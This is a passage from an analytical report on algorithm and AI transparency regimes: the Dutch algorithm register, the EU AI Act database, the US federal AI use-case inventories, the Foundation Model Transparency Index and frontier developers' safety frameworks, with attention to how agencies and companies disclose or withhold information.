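In January 2025 members of parliament asked the government to consider a legal duty to register. Eddie van Marum, the junior minister for digital affairs, replied in a September letter for Ministerie van BZK that he did not think one appropriate "at this moment (yet)". He noted that the register had grown from 675 to 1,000 records since January, that ministries had promised to add their high-risk systems, and that organisations were becoming more aware of the issues. The AI Act had also made it clearer which uses are risky. He expected separate work on automated decisions and risk selection to give organisations more reasons to register.

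Van Marum's main alternative to a duty was auditing. He wanted to turn the Algoritmekader, the government's collection of rules and advice on the responsible use of algorithms, into a standard that independent auditors could use to judge organisations. A municipality's executive would then answer to the elected council for the auditor's statement, and national supervisors would build on that local check. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has coordinated supervision of risky algorithms since 2023.

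Unlike a duty to file alone, an audit would have someone other than the owner examine the claims. But its effect on the register depends on whether the audit standard includes registration. If it does not, an auditor who finds an unregistered fraud model would have no rule to cite against the municipality. Van Marum's growth figures are also weak support for waiting, since an increase of 325 records is small beside Open State's estimate of 16,000 algorithms, even if that estimate is several times too high. A better argument for delay is that small municipalities lack staff, so a duty might only produce hundreds of hurried records like those Janssen examined.

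Policy has since moved towards telling people directly. Parliament had asked the government to inform citizens whenever automated risk selection led to a decision about them. In November 2025 van Marum accepted that if such a tool prompted a check for irregularities and a decision followed, the decision letter must mention the tool, and he suggested that it also link to the register. He gave priority to fraud checks and warned that some agencies would find even this difficult. Such a link could bring the register more readers than anything on its own website, because the person who follows it has just received a decision, has a right to object, and has a specific reason to want to know how the tool works.

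Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (June 2026), the government's response to a study of agencies, reports that none of those interviewed in 2025 mentioned risk selection in their decisions, although some were working on it. Testing for discrimination had begun but was not yet routine. The researchers also suspected that agencies did not recognise all of their risk-selection tools, because the line between ordinary sorting and profiling is unclear. The study was small, and the ministry cautioned against generalising from it.

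The ministry promised to keep filling the register, continue work on the auditable standard, develop methods to test for bias and share knowledge between agencies. It will also study whether risk selection needs a specific basis in law, and it promised to update parliament in October 2026 on possible changes to general administrative law. It did not propose making registration mandatory.

### The European database of high-risk systems

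The European Union will impose that duty for some algorithms. The AI Act's database of high-risk systems covers sensitive areas such as education, employment and public benefits. A company must register such a system before putting it on the market, and a public body must register its own use of it. Public bodies may not use a system that the company has not registered.

The schema requires more than the Dutch one, and the additions would have helped readers of the Avola record. A public body must summarise the findings of its fundamental rights assessment, where the Act requires one, and summarise any data protection assessment. The supplier must usually provide the instructions for use, which must state how accurate the system is. Readers could therefore see a performance figure, though it would be the supplier's and might not match the results in a particular city.

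Only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open the database's closed section for policing, migration and border control. Even there, the Act requires less information, and providers don't have to supply the instructions for use. A tool that assesses entitlement to benefits would normally appear in the public section, but one that helps police judge whether someone will reoffend would be in the closed section. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, go into national registers instead.

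The database covers only AI, so it will not replace the Dutch register. Avola follows rules that people wrote, so it probably falls outside the Act, although the city labels comparable decisions about benefits as high-risk. Most of the impactful algorithms in category B probably fall outside the Act too, so the Netherlands will still rely on voluntary publication for them.

The timetable has also slipped. In November 2025 the Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie expected the Act's rules for high-risk systems to apply to new systems from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay that same month, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system the database covers. High-risk systems that public bodies already use must comply by August 2030.

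## The United States federal inventory of AI uses

Unlike Britain and the Netherlands, the United States has a law that requires its central government to keep and publish a register of its AI. Agencies must also answer questions about the safeguards on their riskiest systems. But each agency decides which of its systems are risky, and readers who want to compare an answer with last year's must first work out which records describe the same system.

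### The duty to publish

President Trump created the inventory by executive order in December 2020 (Federal Register, 2020). Each agency had to list its current and planned uses of AI every year and publish the list as far as law and policy allowed. Agencies also had to check existing systems against a set of principles, such as accuracy and regular monitoring, and, within 120 days, draw up plans to fix or retire any that fell short. The order excluded defence and national security systems, research, and AI inside common products such as word processors, and it gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

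Congress made the duty law in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act. The act's section on inventories, *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (U.S. Code, 2022), requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to make every agency except the Department of Defense keep an inventory and publish it "to the extent practicable". The duty lasts five years, so it will lapse in early 2028 unless Congress extends it.

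The Act leaves the schema to OMB. In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB told agencies to identify the uses that affected people's rights or safety and to apply safeguards to them. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced those instructions with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which merges the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's civil liberties, health or access to a government service. The definition of AI includes even very simple systems that learn from data, but not software that only follows rules people wrote, so a tool like Avola, the Dutch welfare program, would probably need no record.

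OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks for a record of every use, from development to retirement, and tells agencies to include a use when in doubt. They may withhold records for reasons permitted by freedom of information law, but not to avoid embarrassment. Agencies list twenty common tasks, such as summarising reports or writing first drafts, in a separate file, where they need only confirm that they use commercial AI for them.

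Nine fields about risk are compulsory only for high-impact uses in full operation. Agencies answer one of them, on the system's potential impacts, in their own words. For the other eight, they pick from a list to show whether they have tested the system, assessed its impact, trained its operators, set up an appeal process and so on. There is no field for the test results, so readers can learn that an assessment exists without learning how often the system is wrong, as in the Dutch register.

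### The first inventories

A Stanford study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho found in 2023 that roughly half or more of federal agencies had not yet published the inventories the order required, according to the literature review in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Three agencies reported no uses of AI. Of the other 20, five had given full information about every use and 15 had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. Some had left out required facts, such as whether a system was in operation, and two had listed software that they later decided was not AI. A single faulty record was enough to put an agency among the 15, so the figure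 doesn't measure how much information was missing.

GAO told all 15 agencies to correct their inventories. By the summer of 2024, at least eight had still not satisfied GAO, including the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had offered its 2023 inventory as proof of progress. In a separate audit, GAO recommended that DHS start verifying that its submissions were accurate. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, more than five years after the executive order.

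### More records, but how much more AI?

| Release | Records | Fields in the public file | Records in the top risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 | not asked |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 | 351 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | 445 |

The counts of records and fields come from Das and colleagues. The risk figures come from *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Brookings Institution, a research institute.

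News outlets reported different figures for the 2025 increase because they used different totals for 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported a rise of nearly 70%, which fits the 69% increase from the 2,133 records in the final 2024 file. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reported a 105% rise from a total of 1,757. That smaller total was probably preliminary, from before the last agencies had filed, so 69% is the better figure.

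Neither percentage measures growth in the use of AI. NASA went from 18 records to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI. It had started to report research projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the government's total rose by 51%. Earlier, GAO had counted about 1,200 uses for the 2022 fiscal year, with NASA among the two largest contributors, but OMB's 2023 file contained only 710. The government is unlikely to have abandoned hundreds of systems in one year and then tripled its use of AI in the next.

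The number of records is also a poor measure of how much agencies use AI. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were plans or pilots, and about 9% of all records in 2025 were for retired systems. Some of the most widely used AI adds little to the total. In the separate file for commercial products, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft's Copilot, and an agency can give tens of thousands of employees a chatbot without adding a record to the 3,611. Use has certainly grown, but the inventory cannot show by how much. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

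### Following one system from year to year

Most research on registers examines one release at a time. In November 2026, Das and colleagues published a comparison of all three federal releases to find out whether agencies' descriptions of the same systems were getting better or worse.

To do this they had to match the records themselves. Agencies are supposed to give each use a permanent identifier, but OMB lets them delete that column from the versions they publish. The combined 2024 file had no identifiers at all, and 704 of the 2025 records had none. The researchers therefore started with titles. Within each agency they paired records whose titles were the same, or where one title began with the other, and this gave 1,162 pairs between 2024 and 2025. They scored every possible pair among the remaining records for similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1:

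score = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau.

An algorithm then chose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total score, and Das checked by hand the 186 pairs that passed a threshold. Das accepted 170, such as "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" matched with "Taxpayer 90", and rejected 16, including "Climate Change Assessment Tool" matched with "DHS Asset Assessment Tool". The final 1,332 pairs cover 62% of the 2024 records. Agencies may have dropped, merged or renamed the others, so the findings apply best to systems whose names stayed stable.

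The researchers also used each year's instructions to determine which fields each record required, and compared answers only where both years required one. Otherwise they would have counted agencies as failing to answer questions that OMB no longer asked. This left 548 pairs on how an agency had acquired a system, but only 26 on whether it had done an impact assessment.

Each release of the inventory replaces the last one, so readers have to reconstruct what changed. Das and colleagues call this "palimpsestic accountability", after the palimpsest, a manuscript scraped clean and written over.

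For 2025, OMB dropped the fields on whether a system could act without direct human involvement, whether people could opt out, how agencies told people that they were using AI, and what agencies had done about systems that performed worse for some demographic groups. It also dropped a field on documentation, which only 17.2% of the 2024 records had reported as complete. Dropping fields can make an inventory look better, because the missing information no longer counts as an omission by the agency.

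Some of the changes made the inventory more informative. OMB added fields on operator training and fail-safes, and reworded the question about who had developed a system. Agencies left under 3% of required answers blank, down from about one in five.

### Agencies that classify themselves out of a duty

The risk category matters more than any single question because it determines who has to answer the nine risk fields. Das and colleagues' figures imply that about 227 of the 445 high-impact uses were in full operation in 2025. The fields on testing, monitoring, training and appeals were compulsory only for those in full operation, about 6% of the inventory.

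OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and assessing asylum applications. An agency can still decide that a particular system does not meet the definition of high-impact, if an official documents the decision for the agency's chief AI officer. The agency therefore decides for itself whether it must test and monitor the system. New York City's law on hiring software leaves employers a similar choice.

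Among the matched records, agencies had labelled 272 uses as affecting rights or safety in 2024. A year later, they labelled 228 of these high-impact and the other 44, about one in six, not. Sixteen of the 44 moved to a category for uses that are "presumed" high-impact but found not to be, which requires a written justification. The other 28 became "not high-impact", which requires none, and agencies gave no explanation for 18 of them. Brookings matched the records separately and found a similar share, with 175 uses keeping the top category and 32 losing it. Das and colleagues also found 13 uses that moved the other way, from neither risk category in 2024 to high-impact in 2025.

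Some of the downgrades may be correct, and OMB's change of definition may explain others. Sources differ on how much the definition changed. Brookings contrasts the new "principal basis" wording with an older definition that covered AI with a significant influence on an outcome, while Das and colleagues note that the 2024 definition already referred to a principal basis. Officials usually combine an AI system's output with other evidence, so they can nearly always argue that the output was not a principal basis for what they did. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

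The written justifications rarely establish whether a system meets OMB's definition. All 32 Justice Department records in the "presumed" category contain the same sentence, which restates the definition and adds that the system does not meet it. One of these records is for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial product. The department described the product's outputs in the same words in 2024 and 2025, but moved it out of the rights-impacting category. The department had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and no longer had to answer it in 2025. Across all agencies, 109 justifications contained only 69 different texts.

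Two offices can also classify the same tool differently. PATTERN scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. In 2025, the Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not, although both belong to the Justice Department.

Self-classification also undermines unravelling. A sceptical reader can treat a blank field as bad news if the agency was supposed to fill it. But once the agency has reclassified the system so that it no longer has to fill the field, the reader must dispute the classification before drawing that conclusion.

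### A record that lost its contents

Some answers were added and others disappeared between the two years, even where the question and the duty to answer it stayed the same. Agencies had to state in both years whether each of 485 matched uses involved personally identifiable information. Of these uses, 102 gained an answer and 90 lost one. The Justice Department, which had left the question blank throughout 2024, accounted for 100 of the gains, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for 76 of the losses.

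The VA's Care Assessment Needs Score estimates how likely a patient is to be admitted to hospital or to die. In 2024 the VA listed the data behind the score, including diagnoses, laboratory results, medications, vital signs and social history. It named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as inputs. It also stated that the system involved no personally identifiable information, which is surprising for a score based on patients' medical histories.

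This was informative even though it included no error rate. A researcher would know to ask whether the score underestimates the needs of some racial groups, and an auditor would have good reason to question the answer about personal information. In the 2025 record, the VA left all three fields blank. Someone who read only that release would not learn that race was ever an input, and comparing the two releases would not reveal whether the VA had changed the model or only the paperwork.

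The VA had answered the question about personal information in nearly all of its 2024 records, but left it blank in all 159 of the 2025 records where an answer was required, so the blanks probably came from a decision or mistake that affected the whole department's filing. Friedler also noticed that the VA's records contained less information than before. She told FedScoop that the department might be taking as much care as it used to, but that she now had "a lot less confidence" in it. Unravelling depends on readers being suspicious of silence, as she was, but she could be suspicious only because she remembered the previous year's release.

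### Missing safeguards and the April deadline

Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in full operation in 2025 lacked some required information about how the agency was managing risk. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1% of these uses. The Justice Department answered "in progress" for every use, and the Department of Veterans Affairs always left the field blank.

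These figures measure the records, and the systems themselves may be better or worse. Brookings' 85% includes any use with at least one of nine fields blank. The VA also strongly affects the averages because it ran about 94 of the roughly 227 systems. Without it, the share reporting established training would be about 31%, still low for tools that can affect someone's liberty or medical treatment.

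Some agencies could also say that the safeguards were not yet due when they first published their inventories. OMB had given them until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices for high-impact AI in place, and told them to stop using any system that did not comply. In principle, this is a much stronger sanction than the British government's control of spending.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers 28 agencies that the news site contacted about the deadline. The VA had filled in all nine fields for 90 systems and moved four others to "retired" or back to "pre-deployment", where the requirements do not apply. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Copilot, as not high-impact. The new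 classification may well be right for an office assistant, but it also removed the duty to report safeguards. Waivers, which let an agency skip a safeguard if it publishes its reasons, were rare. Five departments, including Justice and DHS, had neither updated their inventories nor replied.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the update DHS published in July with the January version. DHS had filled in most of the missing risk fields and retired four systems, including Hurricane Score, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. But DHS also downgraded a border agency's identity-checking tool without giving a reason and deleted the answers about its safeguards. ICE moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot",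 a stage exempt from most of the requirements, and deleted its answers too.

The deadline therefore had some effect. Agencies answered questions they had left blank, and a few systems went out of service. DHS did not explain why it ended Hurricane Score, so nobody outside the department knows whether the inventory contributed to the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool had not worked. None of the reporting mentions a penalty for agencies that missed the deadline, and DHS apparently ran some high-impact systems from April to July without publishing the required information about their safeguards.

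### What readers learned anyway

The federal inventory has gaps, but it has had more serious readers than the British or Dutch registers, and they have studied the contents of the records as well as counting them. GAO used the inventories of 11 agencies to measure the spread of generative AI and found that reported uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to Citizens Against Government Waste's *Artificial intelligence the smart play is stay out of the way*. Brookings used the federal inventories to show that adoption is concentrated, with five large agencies accounting for more than half of all records in each of the three years. FedScoop's reporters found two tools at the health department for identifying grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

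DHS's records have attracted the most attention. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the data company Palantir first appeared in the department's inventory in January 2026. One of its products, ELITE, uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. DHS had put ELITE in the "presumed" category, along with 45 other active uses, on the grounds that ELITE's outputs were only standardised addresses. The justification was brief but specific enough for critics to test against what officers do with the addresses.

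The July update showed that ICE had been using an AI translation service in immigration interviews since June 2025, though for a year the public inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, praised the new record for naming the supplier, the risks and the measures against them, but criticised the delay.

The inventory also gave new details about Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. The news site 404 Media had already revealed the app's existence, and Democratic lawmakers were already trying to restrict it. In the January inventory, DHS disclosed that agents had been using the app since May 2025. ICE also acknowledged that it had not finished an impact assessment and had no appeal process for people the app misidentified.

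## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

AI companies have no official register to file in, but many have documented their models voluntarily for years. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short format for this documentation. Model cards became a standard feature of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards from the site. Developers most often filled in the section on how a model was trained, and least often the sections on its environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

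As in the Dutch register, some of those gaps are innocent, because a small team that gives its model away may never have tested it thoroughly. Large companies do test their models, so an empty section from one of them is more likely to mean that it is withholding results. In October 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores such companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, that people adapt for many products. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

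### How a company earns a point

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), 34 indicators cover the inputs to a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 cover its use, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

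In 2025, the researchers asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports themselves from public documents, with help from an AI agent. For the average company, the agent found useful information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators, and missed information that they had found on eight. Specialists can spend weeks searching and still overlook that much, so an ordinary reader has little chance of finding it.

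Two researchers then scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its provisional scores and could contest them by pointing to something the researchers had overlooked or by disclosing more. This stage raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and by 19 for the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. Those are large changes when the final average is only 41. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a score depends considerably on how much effort a company puts into the process.

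One indicator covers how a company acquired its training data. A company earns the point by stating which of seven listed methods it used, such as crawling the web, licensing data or paying people to write new examples. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index, includes OpenAI's answer. OpenAI wrote that it had trained its o3 model on public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers had provided or generated. The scorers gave this answer zero because the exact methods were "unclearly stated". A reader cannot tell, for example, whether OpenAI used text that other models had written.

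IBM passed because, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, it named all four ways it acquires training data: existing public datasets, web crawling, licences and synthetic data from other models. Because the list is complete, a reader can infer that IBM did not train on its customers' prompts. OpenAI's answer scored zero, the same as a blank, even though it disclosed that the company trains on information from users, which many of them would want to know.

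IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and AI21 Labs scored 66. Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Companies disclosed least about inputs, averaging 9 points out of 34, compared with 18 out of 36 on use.

The pattern of omissions resembles the one on Hugging Face. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. This overlap matters because a model that has already seen the answers will look better than it is. Wan and colleagues think that companies publish tests of ability because good results help sales, and hold back risk results because these could help someone sue them.

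### Why scores rose in 2024

For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, they asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 agreed. They kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for awarding a point. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44, and accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise between editions. The rest may come from newer models, a different group of companies, and facts that the earlier search missed.

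Some of the new information was substantial. Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, and estimated the resulting emissions at 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Scores on computing power rose from 17% of the available points to 51%. Other disclosures were easy for companies to make. Scores on data labour, the work of people who write or label training examples, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several companies said they used no outside workers. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

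Companies provided much of the information missing in 2023 once someone asked for it, so they had evidently not firmly decided to withhold it. Some told the researchers they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. But companies were much more willing to answer some questions than others. Scores on access to training data fell from 20% to 7%, and no company earned a point for describing which people or industries its models affected.

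### How much transparency disappeared in 2025

The average then fell by 17 points, from 57.9 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about six points, from 55.3 to 49.2. The other 11 or so points came from a change in which companies were scored. Five developers from the 2024 edition, with an average score of 62.6, were not in the 2025 edition, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

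Even the six-point fall depends heavily on one company. France's Mistral dropped from 55 to 18, while the average for the other eight fell only from 55.4 to 53.1. Mistral submitted its own report in 2024, on a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. In 2025 the researchers compiled its report, on a model with private weights. On the other hand, IBM's gain of 31 points raised the overall average, although seven of the nine companies lost points and the median change was a loss of six.

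Six companies have been in every edition:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

All six companies lost points in 2025. Their average is still seven points higher than in 2023, but only because of AI21 Labs and Amazon. The other four average 38, down from 44.5 in 2023.

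The researchers had also changed most of the indicators. They kept only nine of the 100 unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones, and added 55 new ones. Many became harder. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A few rules became more lenient. A company that does not know its energy use because a cloud provider holds the figures can now earn the point by explaining this.

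Still, some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, the computing power and energy it used, and the resulting emissions, but it disclosed none of these for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft as the supplier of its computing power. Meta had disclosed the type and number of chips it used, but now gave only the type and the total hours they ran. It also published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Wan and colleagues give these cases as examples without a total, so it is unclear how much of the fall in scores comes from withdrawn information and how much from harder questions. Comparing scores on the nine unchanged indicators would help separate the two, although nine is a small sample.

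Stanford HAI's article on the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), mentions the new criteria and the new companies, but its headline is too general. The headline fairly describes Meta and OpenAI, but a fall of 17 points greatly overstates the change for the industry as a whole.

There appears to be no 2026 edition yet. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published the 2025 edition in a journal as *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They expected developers to disclose more about their training data by the next edition, because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of it.

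### Ranking as an incentive

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

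A company can avoid a low score by declining to take part. Microsoft scored close to the average in 2024 but has no score for 2025, and only readers who check the list of companies that refused will notice. Unravelling would require readers to assume the worst about Microsoft, and leaving a company out of the index does little to prompt that assumption. The researchers can reduce this advantage by scoring companies that decline, as they did with six of the companies that submitted nothing.

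Those six averaged 25, compared with 54 for the companies that wrote their own reports. Part of this gap comes from the method, because a company can reveal facts that no search would find. To estimate how much, the researchers compared scores on six indicators that depend on something necessarily public, such as terms of use or downloadable weights. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others 3.5. The companies that didn't write reports seem to be less open, but the overall scores exaggerate the difference.

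The largest American developers have similar scores. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry group for AI safety called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. They also considered whether the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, but knew of no evidence that it does.

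The indicator scores partly support the interpretation that the companies are all aiming for the middle. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators. Google and Amazon are only two points apart in total but differ on 18 indicators, so similar totals can reflect different choices. Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70 indicators. It also reached the middle by falling 29 points in a year, which is hard to explain as a steady effort to avoid a bad ranking. With only five companies, the interpretation remains a guess.

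Customers may influence a company's transparency more than the ranking does. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on its legal and technical risks, so it has reason to ask about them and can choose another supplier if the answers are poor. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, researcher Heiko Ludwig describes the company's pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". But selling mainly to businesses does not guarantee openness, since Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

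Disclosure is also riskier for some companies than for others. IBM estimates that it spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, a tiny sum by the standards of the largest developers, so it has less to lose if a competitor learns how it built the model. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic gave a standard reply on 27 indicators that the information was proprietary. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power also disclose the least about it.

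Security is sometimes a weaker reason for withholding information than companies suggest. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft, and found that 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described their protections. Wan and colleagues say that the index prompted some of these disclosures. This is a modest success for public ranking, though companies could answer the question in general terms.

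### What the score measures

A company earns a point when its answer meets the researchers' standard for that question, so one that published alarming test results would earn the same point as one that published excellent results. That is reasonable for a measure of transparency, but it limits what the scores show. IBM's score of 95 is nearly seven times xAI's, but that ratio doesn't measure the relative safety of their models.

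Equal weights cause a more serious problem. Every company earned a point for publishing its terms of use, and that point counts as much as one for testing a model's risks before release. Some facts also count several times. IBM earned three points for stating that it had acquired no new data from human workers: one for the sources of such data, one for the instructions to workers and one for their pay and conditions.

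The questions on computing power have a similar overlap. In the sample answers that the researchers give to companies, an imaginary developer estimates its energy use by dividing the amount of computation by a standard conversion factor. It then multiplies this figure by other standard factors to estimate its carbon emissions and water use. A company can therefore earn four points by disclosing the amount of computation, and may lose all four by keeping it secret. Yet the last three answers add little, because any reader could calculate them from the first.

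The scorers judge what a company writes and have no general way to check whether it is true. IBM reports that it licenses data from Scale, among other companies. It also says it did not acquire new human-made data, for which the researchers' guidance mentions Scale AI as a possible source. Both answers may be true, since IBM could have licensed an existing dataset, but the scorers awarded points for both without access to the contract. Some of IBM's answers also concern a different version of the model. The index lists the flagship as Granite 3.3, but IBM's computing power figures and risk scores are for Granite 3.0, so a customer of the newer version would need to ask whether they still apply.

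Companies can also tailor their answers to the scorers. In 2025 the researchers supplied a model answer for every indicator, and Wan and colleagues observe that almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of these examples. In one case, IBM used nearly the same words as the model answer to explain that it could not reveal what it pays a supplier, and it earned the point. Most of its answers do contain real names and figures, and a shared format makes companies easier to compare. But such close imitation makes it harder to know whether a high score reflects openness or skill at completing the form.

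Bommasani and colleagues had acknowledged much of this in 2024. They warned that companies can treat transparency as a game or use it to distract from larger questions, and that a yes-or-no score loses detail. They admitted that they had usually rounded up when an answer deserved half a point. They also let companies choose which model to submit and could not verify that it was the most important one. They reply that transparency works only alongside auditors, outside experts and the people the technology affects, and they encourage researchers and journalists to study the disclosures, which contain much more than the scores. The 2025 edition addresses some of the criticism with stricter questions. For example, scorers now accept that outsiders can reproduce a company's tests only if the company publishes its code and prompts.

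Publishing the reports also helps outsiders judge the researchers' independence. Stanford's centre has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the index's leading authors, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. The team states that the partnerships did not affect its work. Anyone who doubts this can read each company's answers alongside the scorers' reasons and recalculate the totals with different weights.

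Checking whether the companies' answers are true would require access to their records. A company earns one of the index's indicators by letting an independent organisation see its training data. Only IBM earned it, for giving access to Schellman, a firm that audited it for an international standard on managing AI. An auditor with that access could test IBM's claims about its data, which the index's scorers cannot do, but granting it added only one point to IBM's score.

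## Safety frameworks and model reports that frontier developers publish by choice

Stanford's index scores companies on questions its researchers chose. Frontier developers have also made promises, mostly at the request of governments, about what they will test and publish. Nobody could fine them for breaking these promises at the time, but laws in California and the European Union now cover some of the documents they promised to publish.

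### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September and Apple the following July, making 16 in total. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, to guard them against theft, and to publish reports on what each significant new model could and could not do. The study led by Jennifer Wang that found 11 of the 16 had disclosed nothing about theft also scored their disclosures about the other promises. The average company earned a little over half of the available points. Some may have had less to disclose, because the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything available in mid-2023, and several signatories may never have built one.

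At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain which risks the company considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found frameworks from 12 companies and named six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. xAI had only a draft ready in February and published its final version in August.

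The G7 countries chose something closer to a register. In October 2023 they agreed a code of conduct for AI developers as part of the Hiroshima process, and the OECD later built a reporting framework around it. The OECD opened the framework in February 2025 and published the first answers that April. By September, 20 organisations had filed. They all answer the same questions, so readers can compare companies and notice gaps, but they answer in their own words and the OECD does not verify what they write.

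More recently, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed what the 12 frameworks oblige each company to do. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored every framework on each criterion from 0% to 100%. A bare mention scored 10% and a moderately detailed commitment 50%. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will".

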